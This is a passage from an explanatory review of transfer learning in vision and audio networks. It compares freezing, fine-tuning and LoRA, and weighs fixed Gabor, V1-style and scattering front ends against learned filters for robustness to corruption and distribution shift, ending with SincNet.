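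The researchers then made the groups as different as possible by putting man-made objects in one and natural objects in the other. By the last copied layer, accuracy had fallen by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Babaiee and colleagues later copied filters between networks trained on these two kinds of object without losing any accuracy, even in deep layers, but they copied only the spatial filters and retrained the mixing weights. So a deep layer may be specific to its task mainly in how it combines feature maps, although the networks in the two studies differ in many other ways.

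Freezing one or two copied layers was harmless, but fine-tuning the copied layers worked better. Networks that started with A's layers and trained all of them on B scored 1.6 points higher on average than networks trained on B alone, and 2.1 points higher when they started with at least five of A's layers. Longer training explains little of this, because networks that started with B's own layers gained only about 0.2 points from the same extra training.

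Group B had 645,000 images, so this is not evidence about small datasets. In a side experiment, Yosinski and colleagues trained the network from random weights on fewer images of all 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 55.2% with up to 1,300 images per class to 38.4% with 250, and to chance level with 100. They attribute the chance-level accuracy to training that failed to converge, so better settings might have prevented it.

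Frozen random layers did much worse than frozen layers taken from a trained network. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three. Jarrett and colleagues, by contrast, had success with random filters on Caltech-101. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the trained networks in that study were overfitting more, which would have made random filters look better by comparison. They also note that other layer sizes and starting weights might have helped their own random layers.

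### How many layers to freeze at each dataset size

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *On the Impact of Data Set Size in Transfer Learning*, Soekhoe (2016) repeated the experiment with smaller target datasets. Soekhoe used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 object classes with 500 images each, and MiniPlaces2, which has 100 scene classes, such as golf courses and offices, with 1,000 images each. For each dataset, Soekhoe trained AlexNet on half the classes and transferred its layers to the other half. The target half had 50 to 500 images per class for objects and 500 to 1,000 for scenes.

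Freezing the first three layers worked best up to 300 images per class on Tiny-ImageNet and up to 900 on MiniPlaces2. Beyond those sizes, Soekhoe recommends training every layer. The target halves of the datasets had 100 and 50 classes, so these limits correspond to 30,000 and 45,000 images, far more than most small datasets contain. The best number of layers to freeze is less certain, since accuracy peaked with two frozen and the thesis's conclusion recommends two to three. Freezing a fourth lowered accuracy considerably, as expected from Yosinski and colleagues' results.

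The training procedure probably favoured freezing. Every network trained for 10,000 steps, about when a network trained on the full source half began to overfit. Networks trained on smaller sets overfit sooner, so they needed to stop earlier. Fine-tuning also did worse than starting from random weights on MiniPlaces2 at every size above 500 images per class, which suggests that the settings were poorly suited to fine-tuning. The figures of 300 and 900 may therefore depend as much on the training procedure as on the datasets. Each result also averages only two runs, one in each direction between the halves.

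### Medical images

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks trained on everyday photographs help with medical images, which look very different. The study used about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. For the retina photographs, it scored each network by how reliably the network ranked images showing serious diabetic eye disease above the others, the same kind of score Mokhtari and colleagues used.

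They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights and trained another from random weights. They also tried random weights with the same average and spread as each pretrained layer, which keeps the scale of the weights but destroys every feature:

| Retinal images for training | Random start | Random start, pretrained scale | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not reported | 94.6% |
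| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| About 250,000 | 96.4% | not reported | 96.7% |

Pretraining improved results by 2.4 points with 5,000 images but hardly at all with 50,000 or more. At 10,000 images, the scale of the weights accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained, and the other 0.4 came from what the network had learned about images from ImageNet. On the chest X-rays, pretraining improved results for some conditions and worsened them for others.

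Network size also mattered. With 5,000 images, two simpler networks about a third the size of ResNet-50 both scored 93.6% when trained from random weights, and pretraining added at most 0.3 points. Much of pretraining's benefit for ResNet-50 may have come from compensating for the network being too large for the data.

In Mokhtari and colleagues' experiments without privacy, by contrast, pretraining raised the score on 35,000 retinal images from 62.0% to 83.6%. A poorly trained baseline may explain much of that gain, since Raghu and colleagues' network reached 92.2% from random weights with a seventh as many images, though on a different task.

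Pretraining made ResNet-50 learn faster, mostly because of the lowest layers. Raghu and colleagues copied the network's stages one at a time, starting from the bottom, and counted the training steps needed to reach a score of 91%. Copying the first layer saved the most steps, and starting that layer with designed Gabor filters worked just as well. With 5,000 images, copying only the first layer raised the final score from 92.2% to 92.9%, less than a third of the gain from copying every layer. Halving the width of the upper stages and starting them from random weights did not slow learning or reduce accuracy, as long as the lower stages were pretrained.

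The trained filters fit poorly with the idea that first layers turn out much the same whatever the task. One of the small networks did not learn Gabor filters from retinal images, and when it started with ImageNet's Gabor filters, training erased some of them. ResNet-50's first layer changed much less from either starting point. When it started from random values, traces of them remained after training, yet the network scored 96.4%. Apparently, networks do not always learn an edge-detecting first layer from medical images and do not need one to do well on them.

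Raghu and colleagues also froze the lower layers and trained the rest. Frozen ImageNet layers did much better than frozen random ones on the retinal images, but the difference was smaller on the X-rays. Fine-tuning on only 5,000 retinal images still beat the frozen ImageNet layers, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning should always be preferred. One dataset is weak support for such a general recommendation, especially since they used standard training settings throughout. But the result is direct evidence that a few thousand images can be enough to improve transferred layers without severe overfitting.

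### How much data the early layers need

A million photographs may be far more than the early layers require. In Asano and colleagues' experiments, a classifier on first-layer features learned from one photograph did as well as one on features learned from all of ImageNet. They also tested whether such layers could support a whole network. They froze the first two layers of an AlexNet and trained the layers above on all 1.28 million labelled images:

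| First two layers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 42.6% |
| Scattering transform, fixed | 49.2% |
| Learned from one photograph, frozen (best of three methods) | 52.5% |
| Trained with the rest of the network | 59.4% |

Frozen layers learned from one photograph gave accuracy three points higher than the wavelets and ten points higher than random filters, but seven points lower than ordinary training. When Asano and colleagues continued training those layers instead of freezing them, the network recovered its full accuracy.

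More photographs would probably not have closed the gap. With the best of the three methods, a linear classifier on the second layer's features scored 31.5% when the network had trained without labels on one photograph, 29.8% with 1,000 and 32.5% with all 1.28 million. Ordinary training with labels reached 36.3%. Freezing Yosinski and colleagues' first two layers, which had learned from labelled images of other classes, barely reduced accuracy. So the second layer seems to need labels more than additional images, and the labels can come from a different task.

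Besides the single photograph, the training used human knowledge of what shouldn't matter in an image, because someone chose to vary the size, angle and colours of the crops. This knowledge partly substitutes for hand-designed filters, but training still chooses the filters. Someone with 500 images could use the same method on them, although this experiment doesn't show how well it would work, because the upper layers were trained on all of ImageNet.

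### When fine-tuning damages good features

Fine-tuning can make borrowed features worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with linear probing on six datasets. They tested each network on new images from the same source and on images that differed in some way, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches. They also tried training the last layer first and then the whole network:

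| Method | Same source (6 tests) | Different images (10 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A tiny network shows how the damage happens. It computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the feature needs no change and v should be 2. But x₂ is zero in every training example.

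Training only v gives v = 2, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁. With very small steps, v ends at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the network fits all the training examples. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, because no training example involved x₂, so the network outputs 1.25x₂ where it should output 2x₂. Training the last layer first helps because fine-tuning then starts with v at 2, which leaves no error to correct, and the feature stays intact.

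In a real network trained on animal photographs, fine-tuning changed the features of new images from the same source about 17 times as much as the two-step method did.

On images from the same source, linear probing beat fine-tuning on only one of the six datasets, the sketches, by 89.4% to 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest the dataset's fairly small size, about 20,000 training images, as a possible reason. Training in two steps reached 91.6%. Linear probing also depends on good pretrained features. When the researchers used a weaker pretrained network for the animal photographs, fine-tuning did better on both kinds of test image.

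Linear probing freezes nearly the whole network, so these results don't isolate the effect of freezing the early layers. They do suggest a reason to freeze borrowed layers temporarily. An untrained last layer produces large errors, and correcting them disturbs features that were already useful. Once the last layer has learned to use those features, keeping them frozen helps less.

### When the early layers need to change

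Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, reversed the usual rule by training the first layers and freezing the later ones. They adapted a network trained on CIFAR-10 to images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, using a small set of labelled examples (1,000 in their main illustration). The network scored 52.6% without adaptation, 79.9% after fine-tuning every layer, and 82.8% after fine-tuning only the first block of layers. Training only the first block worked well even with one image per class, and its lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew.

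The explanation is simplest for a camera that swaps red and blue. Exchanging the red and blue weights in each first-layer filter restores its original responses exactly, so no later layer has to change. Lee and colleagues proved that for a two-layer network, changing the first layer can fully undo any reversible linear change to the input, while changing the last layer may not be enough. They also constructed a case with few training examples in which training only the first layer reaches zero error but training both layers never does, because the last layer changes unnecessarily and then fails on inputs missing from the training set.

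They tested this explanation by damaging one part of a trained network with random noise and then retraining one part at a time:

| Part retrained | First block damaged | Third block damaged |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.2% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 46.6% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 92.1% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 62.0% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 92.0% |

Retraining the damaged block worked best in both cases. When the damage was in the first block, freezing that block and retraining only the last layer left accuracy at 33.7%.

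Real datasets can differ in either way. Tissue slides from different hospitals vary in lighting, and training only the first layer of a vision transformer scored 95.6% on them, compared with 92.3% for training all layers and 90.1% for training only the last layer. Satellite images from different regions vary in the shape and spacing of buildings, and training the last three layers scored 44.9% on them, while training only the first layer scored 36.0%, barely better than no adaptation.

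Always freezing early layers assumes that the new images resemble the original training images in fine detail. A new scanner, a different stain or a noisy camera breaks that assumption, and then the early layers most need retraining. This matters especially for small datasets, which often come from specialised equipment.

The results still support freezing some layers. Lee and colleagues compared methods of choosing layers on seven datasets, and on all seven, training only the best block did better than training the whole network, though on two the gain was less than a point. But most of these tests kept the same classes, so the old last layer remained useful. Someone with new classes has to train a new last layer whatever else they freeze. Finding the best block also takes a separate training run for each block. Lee and colleagues tried a shortcut that gave larger steps to layers whose corrections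 were large relative to their weights. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it scored 81.4%, about halfway between full fine-tuning and training only the best block.

### Large pretrained models

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has become a popular alternative to freezing some layers and training others. It keeps a borrowed weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices:

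New weights = W + B·A

A 768-by-768 matrix W has 589,824 weights. At rank 2, B has two columns and A has two rows, so together they have only 3,072 weights to train. Corrections like this can be added to layers throughout the network, which lets early layers change, but only in a few directions.

Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, compared the methods on DTD, the small collection of texture photographs. They used six networks pretrained on ImageNet and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method:

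| Network | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision | 70.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 70.9% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| VMamba | 67.5% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| DeiT | 68.6% | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| ViT | 71.4% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Swin | 77.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing for every network, by four points on average, even though the dataset was small and fine-tuning trained far more weights (over a thousand times as many in the one network for which the paper gives counts). LoRA beat full fine-tuning for five of the six networks. This resembles the earlier calculation for a single weight, in which a partial adjustment beat both fixing the weight and learning it freely. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 16 made little difference. The paper reports no variation between runs, so the smaller gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning are uncertain, but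 the pattern is fairly consistent.

All three methods did far better on DTD than built-in filters. Zhang and colleagues' best network, which started from wavelets, scored 43.3%, while the weakest linear probe here scored 67.5%. The pretrained networks are much larger, but a clinic or laboratory can download them as easily as small ones.

Few-shot tests on radar images also favour some adjustment of the pretrained network. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) compared LoRA with classifiers that read features from several layers of a frozen network. LoRA notably improved results for every pretrained network, especially those that had learned the least about radar images. As with Lee and colleagues' corrupted photographs, freezing the features hurt performance more when the new images were unfamiliar to the network.

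LoRA saves much less memory than one would expect from how few weights it trains. For VMamba, it trained 0.8% as many weights as full fine-tuning but used 67.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 72.3 for full fine-tuning and 11.2 for linear probing. Adjusting an early layer, even slightly, requires propagating gradients back through all the layers above it. Saving memory and time is therefore a good reason to freeze early layers completely, whether or not doing so reduces overfitting.

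*DINO-MX* (2025), a toolkit for training vision transformers, freezes the first N layers by default for these reasons and because early layers tend to learn general features. Users can change N or combine freezing with LoRA. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026), a project to find weeds in drone photographs, also treats the number of trainable blocks as a setting to choose, with a fully frozen network and LoRA at three ranks as other options.

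The right number of layers to freeze also depends on how the borrowed network was trained. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed several vision transformers striped patterns at 36 angles and measured how well each layer's responses preserved the differences in angle. In the DINO models, this structure lasted until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, it had collapsed by about 10%. In MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, it was still strengthening at the last layer. Mohan and colleagues connect this to MAE's published accuracy of about 75% when frozen and 87.8% after fine-tuning. They propose using such measurements to decide how many layers to unfreeze, since a fixed number of "early layers" would mean something different in each model.

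Another reason to freeze layers is to preserve the network's existing abilities. In *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), an image network learned to process point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space) through added units while its original layers stayed frozen, which preserved its accuracy on images. Someone who only wants to classify 500 scans doesn't need the old abilities, and a sensible first step for them is a linear probe, which takes little compute and provides a baseline. They can then try LoRA or unfreeze more layers, and use validation images to judge whether the extra training helps. If the scans come from unusual equipment, they should include the first layer among those they try unfreezing.

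## Test images that differ from the training images

Lee and colleagues had a few labelled images from the new conditions when they retrained early layers, but often none are available. A network trained on clear photographs may have to classify blurred ones, and a robot that learned to recognise objects at one distance may encounter them at another. The training data then cover a narrow range of conditions, even if they are plentiful. A fixed early layer might help by discarding details that change with the conditions.

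The generalisation gap compares training images with new images from the same source, so it does not measure how well a network handles changes such as blur. In *ODF-Net*, Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 86.3% of new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 52.3% of the same photographs after a "glass blur" had scrambled their fine detail. Training on additional clear photographs would narrow the generalisation gap but would not necessarily raise accuracy on the blurred ones.

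### Networks that rely on one pixel

A network can have almost no generalisation gap and still have learned nothing useful about objects. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels and changed a single pixel in each. The pixel's colour and approximate position depended on the image's class. Two standard networks trained on these images classified new images almost perfectly when the pixel matched the class. When the researchers gave each image another class's pixel, accuracy fell to chance or below. On images without the pixel, one of the networks, VGG-16, scored close to chance.

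Faint noise with different statistics for each class had much the same effect. Pretraining on ImageNet, dropout and weight decay all failed to prevent it. One VGG-16 first learned to classify the unaltered photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. After further training on images with the pixel, it scored 0% when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when they were missing.

Even when only 90% of the training images contained the pixel, accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained without it. Weight decay made this drop in accuracy worse, although strong weight decay had helped a great deal in the tuned benchmark, where the training and test images came from the same source.

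Malhotra and colleagues then replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters, all with the same stripe width, and trained the other layers. They repeated this for several widths. When the stripes repeated every four or five pixels or more, accuracy was about the same whether the test images had the right pixel, the wrong pixel or none. The filters also removed the effect of black-and-white speckles, though a mask that slightly brightened or darkened every pixel still had some effect.

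A filter can weaken such a shortcut by responding more strongly to an edge than to a lone pixel. With the 3×3 edge filter whose rows are each −1, 0, 1, an edge where the brightness jumps by 8 gives a response of 24, because all three rows contribute. A lone pixel that is 8 brighter than its surroundings gives at most 8, because it lies under only one weight at a time. Larger filters increase the difference. For a Gabor filter of the kind used here, with stripes repeating every five pixels, an edge produces about five times the response of a lone pixel with the same jump in brightness. If the filter is stretched along the edge, the ratio is about eleven.

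The pixel still leaves a faint trace in the feature maps, which later layers could in principle detect. But the filters make it a weaker clue than the object's outline, and the network apparently learns to rely on the outline. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that reveals the category would still work as a shortcut if it were large enough to pass through the filters.

Networks with the Gabor filters reached about 70% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10, far below the standard result of about 95%. Using greyscale images and only one stripe width at a time probably caused some of the loss. The greyscale images also make the single-pixel result harder to interpret, because they removed the pixel's colour as a clue, while the ordinary networks saw it in colour. The study doesn't show that the filters need to detect edges, because a plain blur would also weaken a lone pixel and the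 study didn't test a blur for comparison.

In a follow-up paper, *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) reported that fixed Gabor filters made networks more tolerant of noise and improved accuracy by around 20 to 35% on new test sets designed to look unlike the training images.

### A first stage modelled on the visual cortex

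The best-known design of this kind is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) presented in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. It replaces a network's first block with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

The fixed stage has 512 channels, each applying Gabor filters to one colour of the image. The researchers drew the filters' angles, stripe widths and sizes at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys. Half the channels model "simple cells" and replace negative responses with zero. The other half model "complex cells" and combine two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, much as the scattering transform does. The stage then adds random noise to every response, with a variance equal to the response, because real V1 neurons vary in roughly this way. The noise stays on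 after training. A learned 1×1 convolution mixes the channels and passes the result to the rest of the network.

Dapello and colleagues trained the networks on all of ImageNet and tested them on corrupted and adversarial images. The corruptions were of 15 common kinds, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. The adversarial images contained tiny changes calculated from the network's weights to cause as many errors as possible. In one of the stronger attacks, no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for a person to notice.

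| ResNet-50 version | Clean images | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Fixed V1 stage with noise | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Fixed V1 stage without noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on adversarial images | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary, trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

The main result, an 18-point gain, was an average over corrupted and adversarial images, and nearly all of it came from the adversarial images. On the corrupted images, which are closer to what a camera produces, the full V1 stage added only 1.2 points, while training on noisy and restyled images added almost 14.

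Without the noise, the filters and cell types raised accuracy by 2.7 points on corrupted images and 4.1 points on adversarial images, but lowered it by 1.3 points on clean images. Adding the noise raised accuracy on adversarial images by another 30.6 points, but lowered it on both clean and corrupted images.

But noise alone was not enough either. When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the network showed less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. VOneNet also kept more than half of its gain on adversarial images when they switched off its noise during the attacks. Training with noise must therefore have changed what the later layers learned, and the fixed filters evidently made that training more effective.

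The average over 15 defects hides some large losses. The V1 stage raised accuracy on pixelated images from 47.0% to 63.3%, but lowered it from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% at low contrast. Without the noise, the scores in fog and at low contrast were almost the same as the ordinary network's. The noise probably lowers accuracy there because both defects weaken the edges. The variance of the noise equals the response, so when a response falls to a quarter of its normal strength, the standard deviation of the noise falls only to half, and the edge is harder to distinguish from the noise.

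Removing the filters with the finest stripes raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points but lowered it by 4.7 points on clean images and 3.8 on adversarial ones. These filters pick up noise along with useful detail, which fits Malhotra and colleagues' results with different stripe widths.

### Does the first stage have to resemble a brain?

Dapello and colleagues first found that, among 30 existing networks, the better a network's units predicted recordings from V1 neurons, the better it tended to resist weak adversarial attacks (correlation 0.85). But VOneNet predicts the recordings about equally well with and without noise, even though the two versions differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Resemblance to V1, at least as measured here, is therefore not enough to explain the resistance. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer supported acceptance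 but remained "somewhat skeptical" and noted the lack of a clear explanation.

The settings taken from monkeys made little difference to adversarial accuracy. Drawing them evenly from the same biological ranges instead changed it by 0.4 points, within the variation between runs. This lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points, about as much as the V1 stage's whole advantage on those images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) claims in its title that a V1-like stage has to match the real neurons to improve robustness. The earlier results give this some support for corrupted images but not for adversarial ones.

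Su and Kempe (2022), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the V1 stage with a scattering transform followed by plain random noise of constant strength. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a common standard and eight times the limit in the earlier tests:

| First stage | Clean images | Adversarial |
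|---|---|---|
| V1 stage with noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 stage without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Scattering with noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Scattering without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, trained on adversarial images | 58.1% | 31.5% |

The V1 stage offered little protection against these stronger attacks. Scattering with noise protected better, though it used no settings based on monkey data. Neither set of fixed filters gave meaningful protection without noise, and adding noise to scattering lowered accuracy on clean images by 20 points.

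Su and Kempe also used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Scattering with noise scored about 40% against it, compared with 26% for the network trained on adversarial images. This ranking is doubtful because AutoAttack did less damage to the noisy networks than the simpler attack did, although it did more damage to the network without noise, as expected. The noisy networks' randomness probably made AutoAttack less effective, so the figures in the table are more reliable.

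### Edge filters beside an ordinary network

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach to the stages of vision before the cortex, and its VOneNets for small images leave out the noise used in earlier designs.

Patel and colleagues' ODF-Net, from November 2026, adds a second pathway to an ordinary network and joins the two near the end. The second pathway applies 16 fixed 3×3 edge filters, set at different angles, to a greyscale copy of the image. It takes the absolute values of the responses and divides each filter's values by their average over the image, so doubling the contrast everywhere changes almost nothing. The learned layers that follow are grouped into blocks, each with a fixed smoothing step that spreads responses to neighbouring positions. If a gap in an outline has a response of 0 and two of its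 four neighbours have responses of 1, one smoothing step raises the gap's response to 0.24.

The researchers trained the networks only on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the same 15 kinds of defect:

| Test images | ResNet-18 | ODF-Net-18 | ResNet-50 | ODF-Net-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| All corruptions, average | 70.2% | 76.0% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
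| Gaussian noise | 62.4% | 73.0% | 59.2% | 75.4% |
| Glass blur | 52.3% | 69.7% | 50.4% | 69.4% |
| Pixelation | 72.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Fog | 75.6% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 66.9% |

The average gain of almost six points is much larger than VOneNet's gain on corrupted images, though the two were measured on different datasets. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network gained 2.3 points and the larger one gained 6.2. The larger network also gained three points on clean images.

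ODF-Net did worse in fog, even though it adds no noise. Patel and colleagues suggest that fog changes the whole image gradually and leaves fine texture readable, so a network that relies on texture loses little. Noise and blur destroy texture but leave the outlines. This explanation assumes that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture, which is now disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025).

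The fixed filters may also explain only part of the improvement. To make room for the second pathway, the researchers removed the ResNet's last group of layers, which holds about three-quarters of ResNet-18's weights. They acknowledge that they did not test the shortened ResNet alone. They did test two other shortened versions, in which the edge pathway could only strengthen or weaken the ordinary features and did not send its own features to the classifier. These versions averaged about 72% on corrupted images, so sending the edge features to the classifier seems to matter, but the full design also has extra learned layers where the pathways join.

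The ordinary networks were also weak, reaching only about 86% on clean CIFAR-10, whereas well-trained networks exceed 95%. They trained for 40 passes without mirrored or shifted copies of the images. Tuning greatly changed the comparisons on small datasets, so a better training recipe might reduce ODF-Net's advantage here. Testing a version of ODF-Net with random filters in the second pathway would help show whether edge detection matters.

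### Training at one camera distance

A filter of one fixed size is poorly suited to changes in distance. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, photographed ten objects on a turntable from four distances and five heights, giving 8,400 images. They trained networks on the images from one distance, about 2,100 if the images were evenly divided, and tested them on images from the other three. The images were greyscale, and the networks with Gabor filters received only the filters' responses.

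They compared four versions of ResNet18. One had no Gabor filters. Another had four filters, one for each of four angles, with stripes repeating every 5.66 pixels and a bright stripe in the centre, which makes them line detectors. A third version added edge detectors of the same width, by shifting the stripes a quarter of a cycle. The last also had line and edge detectors, but its line detectors were wider, with stripes repeating every 8 pixels. Each figure is an average over five runs:

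| Filters before ResNet18 | Trained at 39.5 cm | 47.0 cm | 54.5 cm | 62.0 cm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 83.5% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| Lines, one width | 80.1% | 77.8% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| Lines and edges, same width | 85.3% | 83.5% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| Lines and edges, different widths | 89.5% | 91.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 94.4% |

The two versions that did worse than no filters lost accuracy only when trained on images from the two nearer distances. Morita and Okuno don't explain this, but the filters' sizes may be the reason. An object photographed at 62 cm looks about 64% as large as at 39.5 cm, so a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels at the nearer distance repeats about every 5 pixels at the farther one. Filters of one width can respond strongly to a detail at one distance and miss it at another, whereas learned filters can take on several widths.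 Since the network never receives the original image, it cannot easily recover what the built-in filters miss.

With two filter widths, the narrower filters can respond to some details that have become too small for the wider ones. The last two versions have the same number of filters, so the 3.3-point difference between them comes from the change of width. Adding edge detectors also helped, by 2.9 points on average, probably because line detectors respond weakly at the edge itself.

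The researchers' cropping may have made training up close harder for every version. They enlarged 110-pixel crops for training and 120-pixel crops for testing to the same final size, so objects looked about 8% smaller in the tests. This adds to the shrinkage when the test camera is farther away than in training and partly cancels the enlargement when it is closer.

Even the best version's advantage is uneven. It gained 7.9 points when trained at 47 cm, lost 1.4 at 39.5 cm, and gained less than two at the other distances. The results for the other two networks were:

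| Filters | MobileNetV2, average | AlexNet, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 61.9% |
| Lines, one width | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| Lines and edges, same width | 87.6% | 66.3% |
| Lines and edges, different widths | 88.9% | 68.6% |

The filters helped AlexNet most, and it has the fewest layers of the three networks. Morita and Okuno therefore suggest that Gabor filters could allow shallower networks. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the output of each of the eight blocks in the ResNet18 versions trained at 54.5 cm. With Gabor filters, accuracy peaked at an earlier block, especially with two filter widths.

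This shows that useful features appear sooner, but the early blocks had trained as part of a full 18-layer network. The researchers did not remove the later blocks and train the shorter network, which would have tested whether the filters had freed capacity. AlexNet with the best filters still scored more than 23 points below ResNet18 without filters. AlexNet also has about five times as many weights, so using fewer layers would not by itself make a network small enough for the robots and other small devices that Morita and Okuno have in mind.

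## Fixed and learned filters for sound

Computer vision researchers mostly gave up designed features after AlexNet, but most networks for speech and music still begin with the log-mel spectrogram, a designed stage with no trained weights. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to replace it with filters learned from raw recordings, with mixed results.

### From waveform to spectrogram

A typical speech recording is a list of 16,000 numbers (samples) per second, which trace the rise and fall of air pressure. Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a standard recipe for turning such a list into a log-mel spectrogram:

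| Step | Result for one second of sound |
|---|---|
| Cut the recording into windows of 25 milliseconds, starting one every 10 milliseconds | 100 windows of 400 samples |
| Measure the strength of each frequency in each window, and square it | 100 × 201 numbers |
| Combine neighbouring frequencies into 80 bands | 100 × 80 numbers |
| Take the logarithm | 100 × 80 numbers |

The frequencies in the second step run from 0 to 8,000 hertz, 40 hertz apart. The bands in the third step follow the mel scale, which comes from experiments on how people judge pitch. People notice small differences between low notes more easily than between high ones, so the bands are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. By a common formula, the centres of 80 bands are about 22 hertz apart at the bottom and about 270 hertz apart at the top. The logarithm imitates how people hear loudness. If a speaker steps back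 and the sound's power drops to a quarter, the value in every band falls by the same amount, so the pattern across the bands stays the same.

The result keeps the broad outline of strong and weak frequencies and how that outline changes over time. This outline distinguishes one vowel from another. The result loses fine pitch detail. A voice with a pitch of 133 hertz also contains overtones at 266 hertz, 399 hertz and so on. Above about 3,600 hertz, the bands are farther apart than the overtones, so the overtones blend together. Squaring also discards phase, which is where each wave is in its cycle. Shifting a 400-hertz tone by half a cycle relative to a 200-hertz tone changes the shape of the waveform but hardly changes the spectrogram.

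Filtering, squaring and averaging is close to the first round of a scattering transform. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) points out that mel features share the transform's tolerance of small shifts and stretches, although their designers did not plan this. It also notes weaknesses in the design of mel features: researchers have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the original listening experiments, and some tasks need finer detail at high frequencies than human hearing provides.

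### Two numbers per filter

A network can instead learn its first filters from the waveform. Each filter is a row of weights that slides along the recording. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) reviews early work in which the first layer of such a network tended to learn band-pass filters, which respond to frequencies between a lower and an upper cut-off. These filters are the counterpart of the striped filters in a trained image network.

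Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, built this form into the first layer and let training choose only the two cut-offs, f₁ and f₂. With sinc(x) = sin(x)/x, the weight at position n is:

Weight = 2f₂·sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁·sinc(2πf₁n)

The first term passes every frequency below f₂, and the second removes those below f₁. SincNet learns only these two frequencies for each filter, so its layer of 80 filters has 160 learned parameters. Each filter is 251 samples long, so learning every sample separately would take 20,080. Longer filters are more selective but add no learned parameters.

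The task was to identify a speaker after training on 12 to 15 seconds of speech from each person. That comes to less than 2 hours for the 462 speakers in the TIMIT dataset and 8 to 10 hours for the 2,484 speakers in LibriSpeech. The table shows the share of test sentences that each network assigned to the wrong speaker:

| Input stage | TIMIT | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Mel bands, fixed | 0.86% | 1.55% |
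| Free filters on the waveform | 1.65% | 1.00% |
| SincNet | 0.85% | 0.96% |

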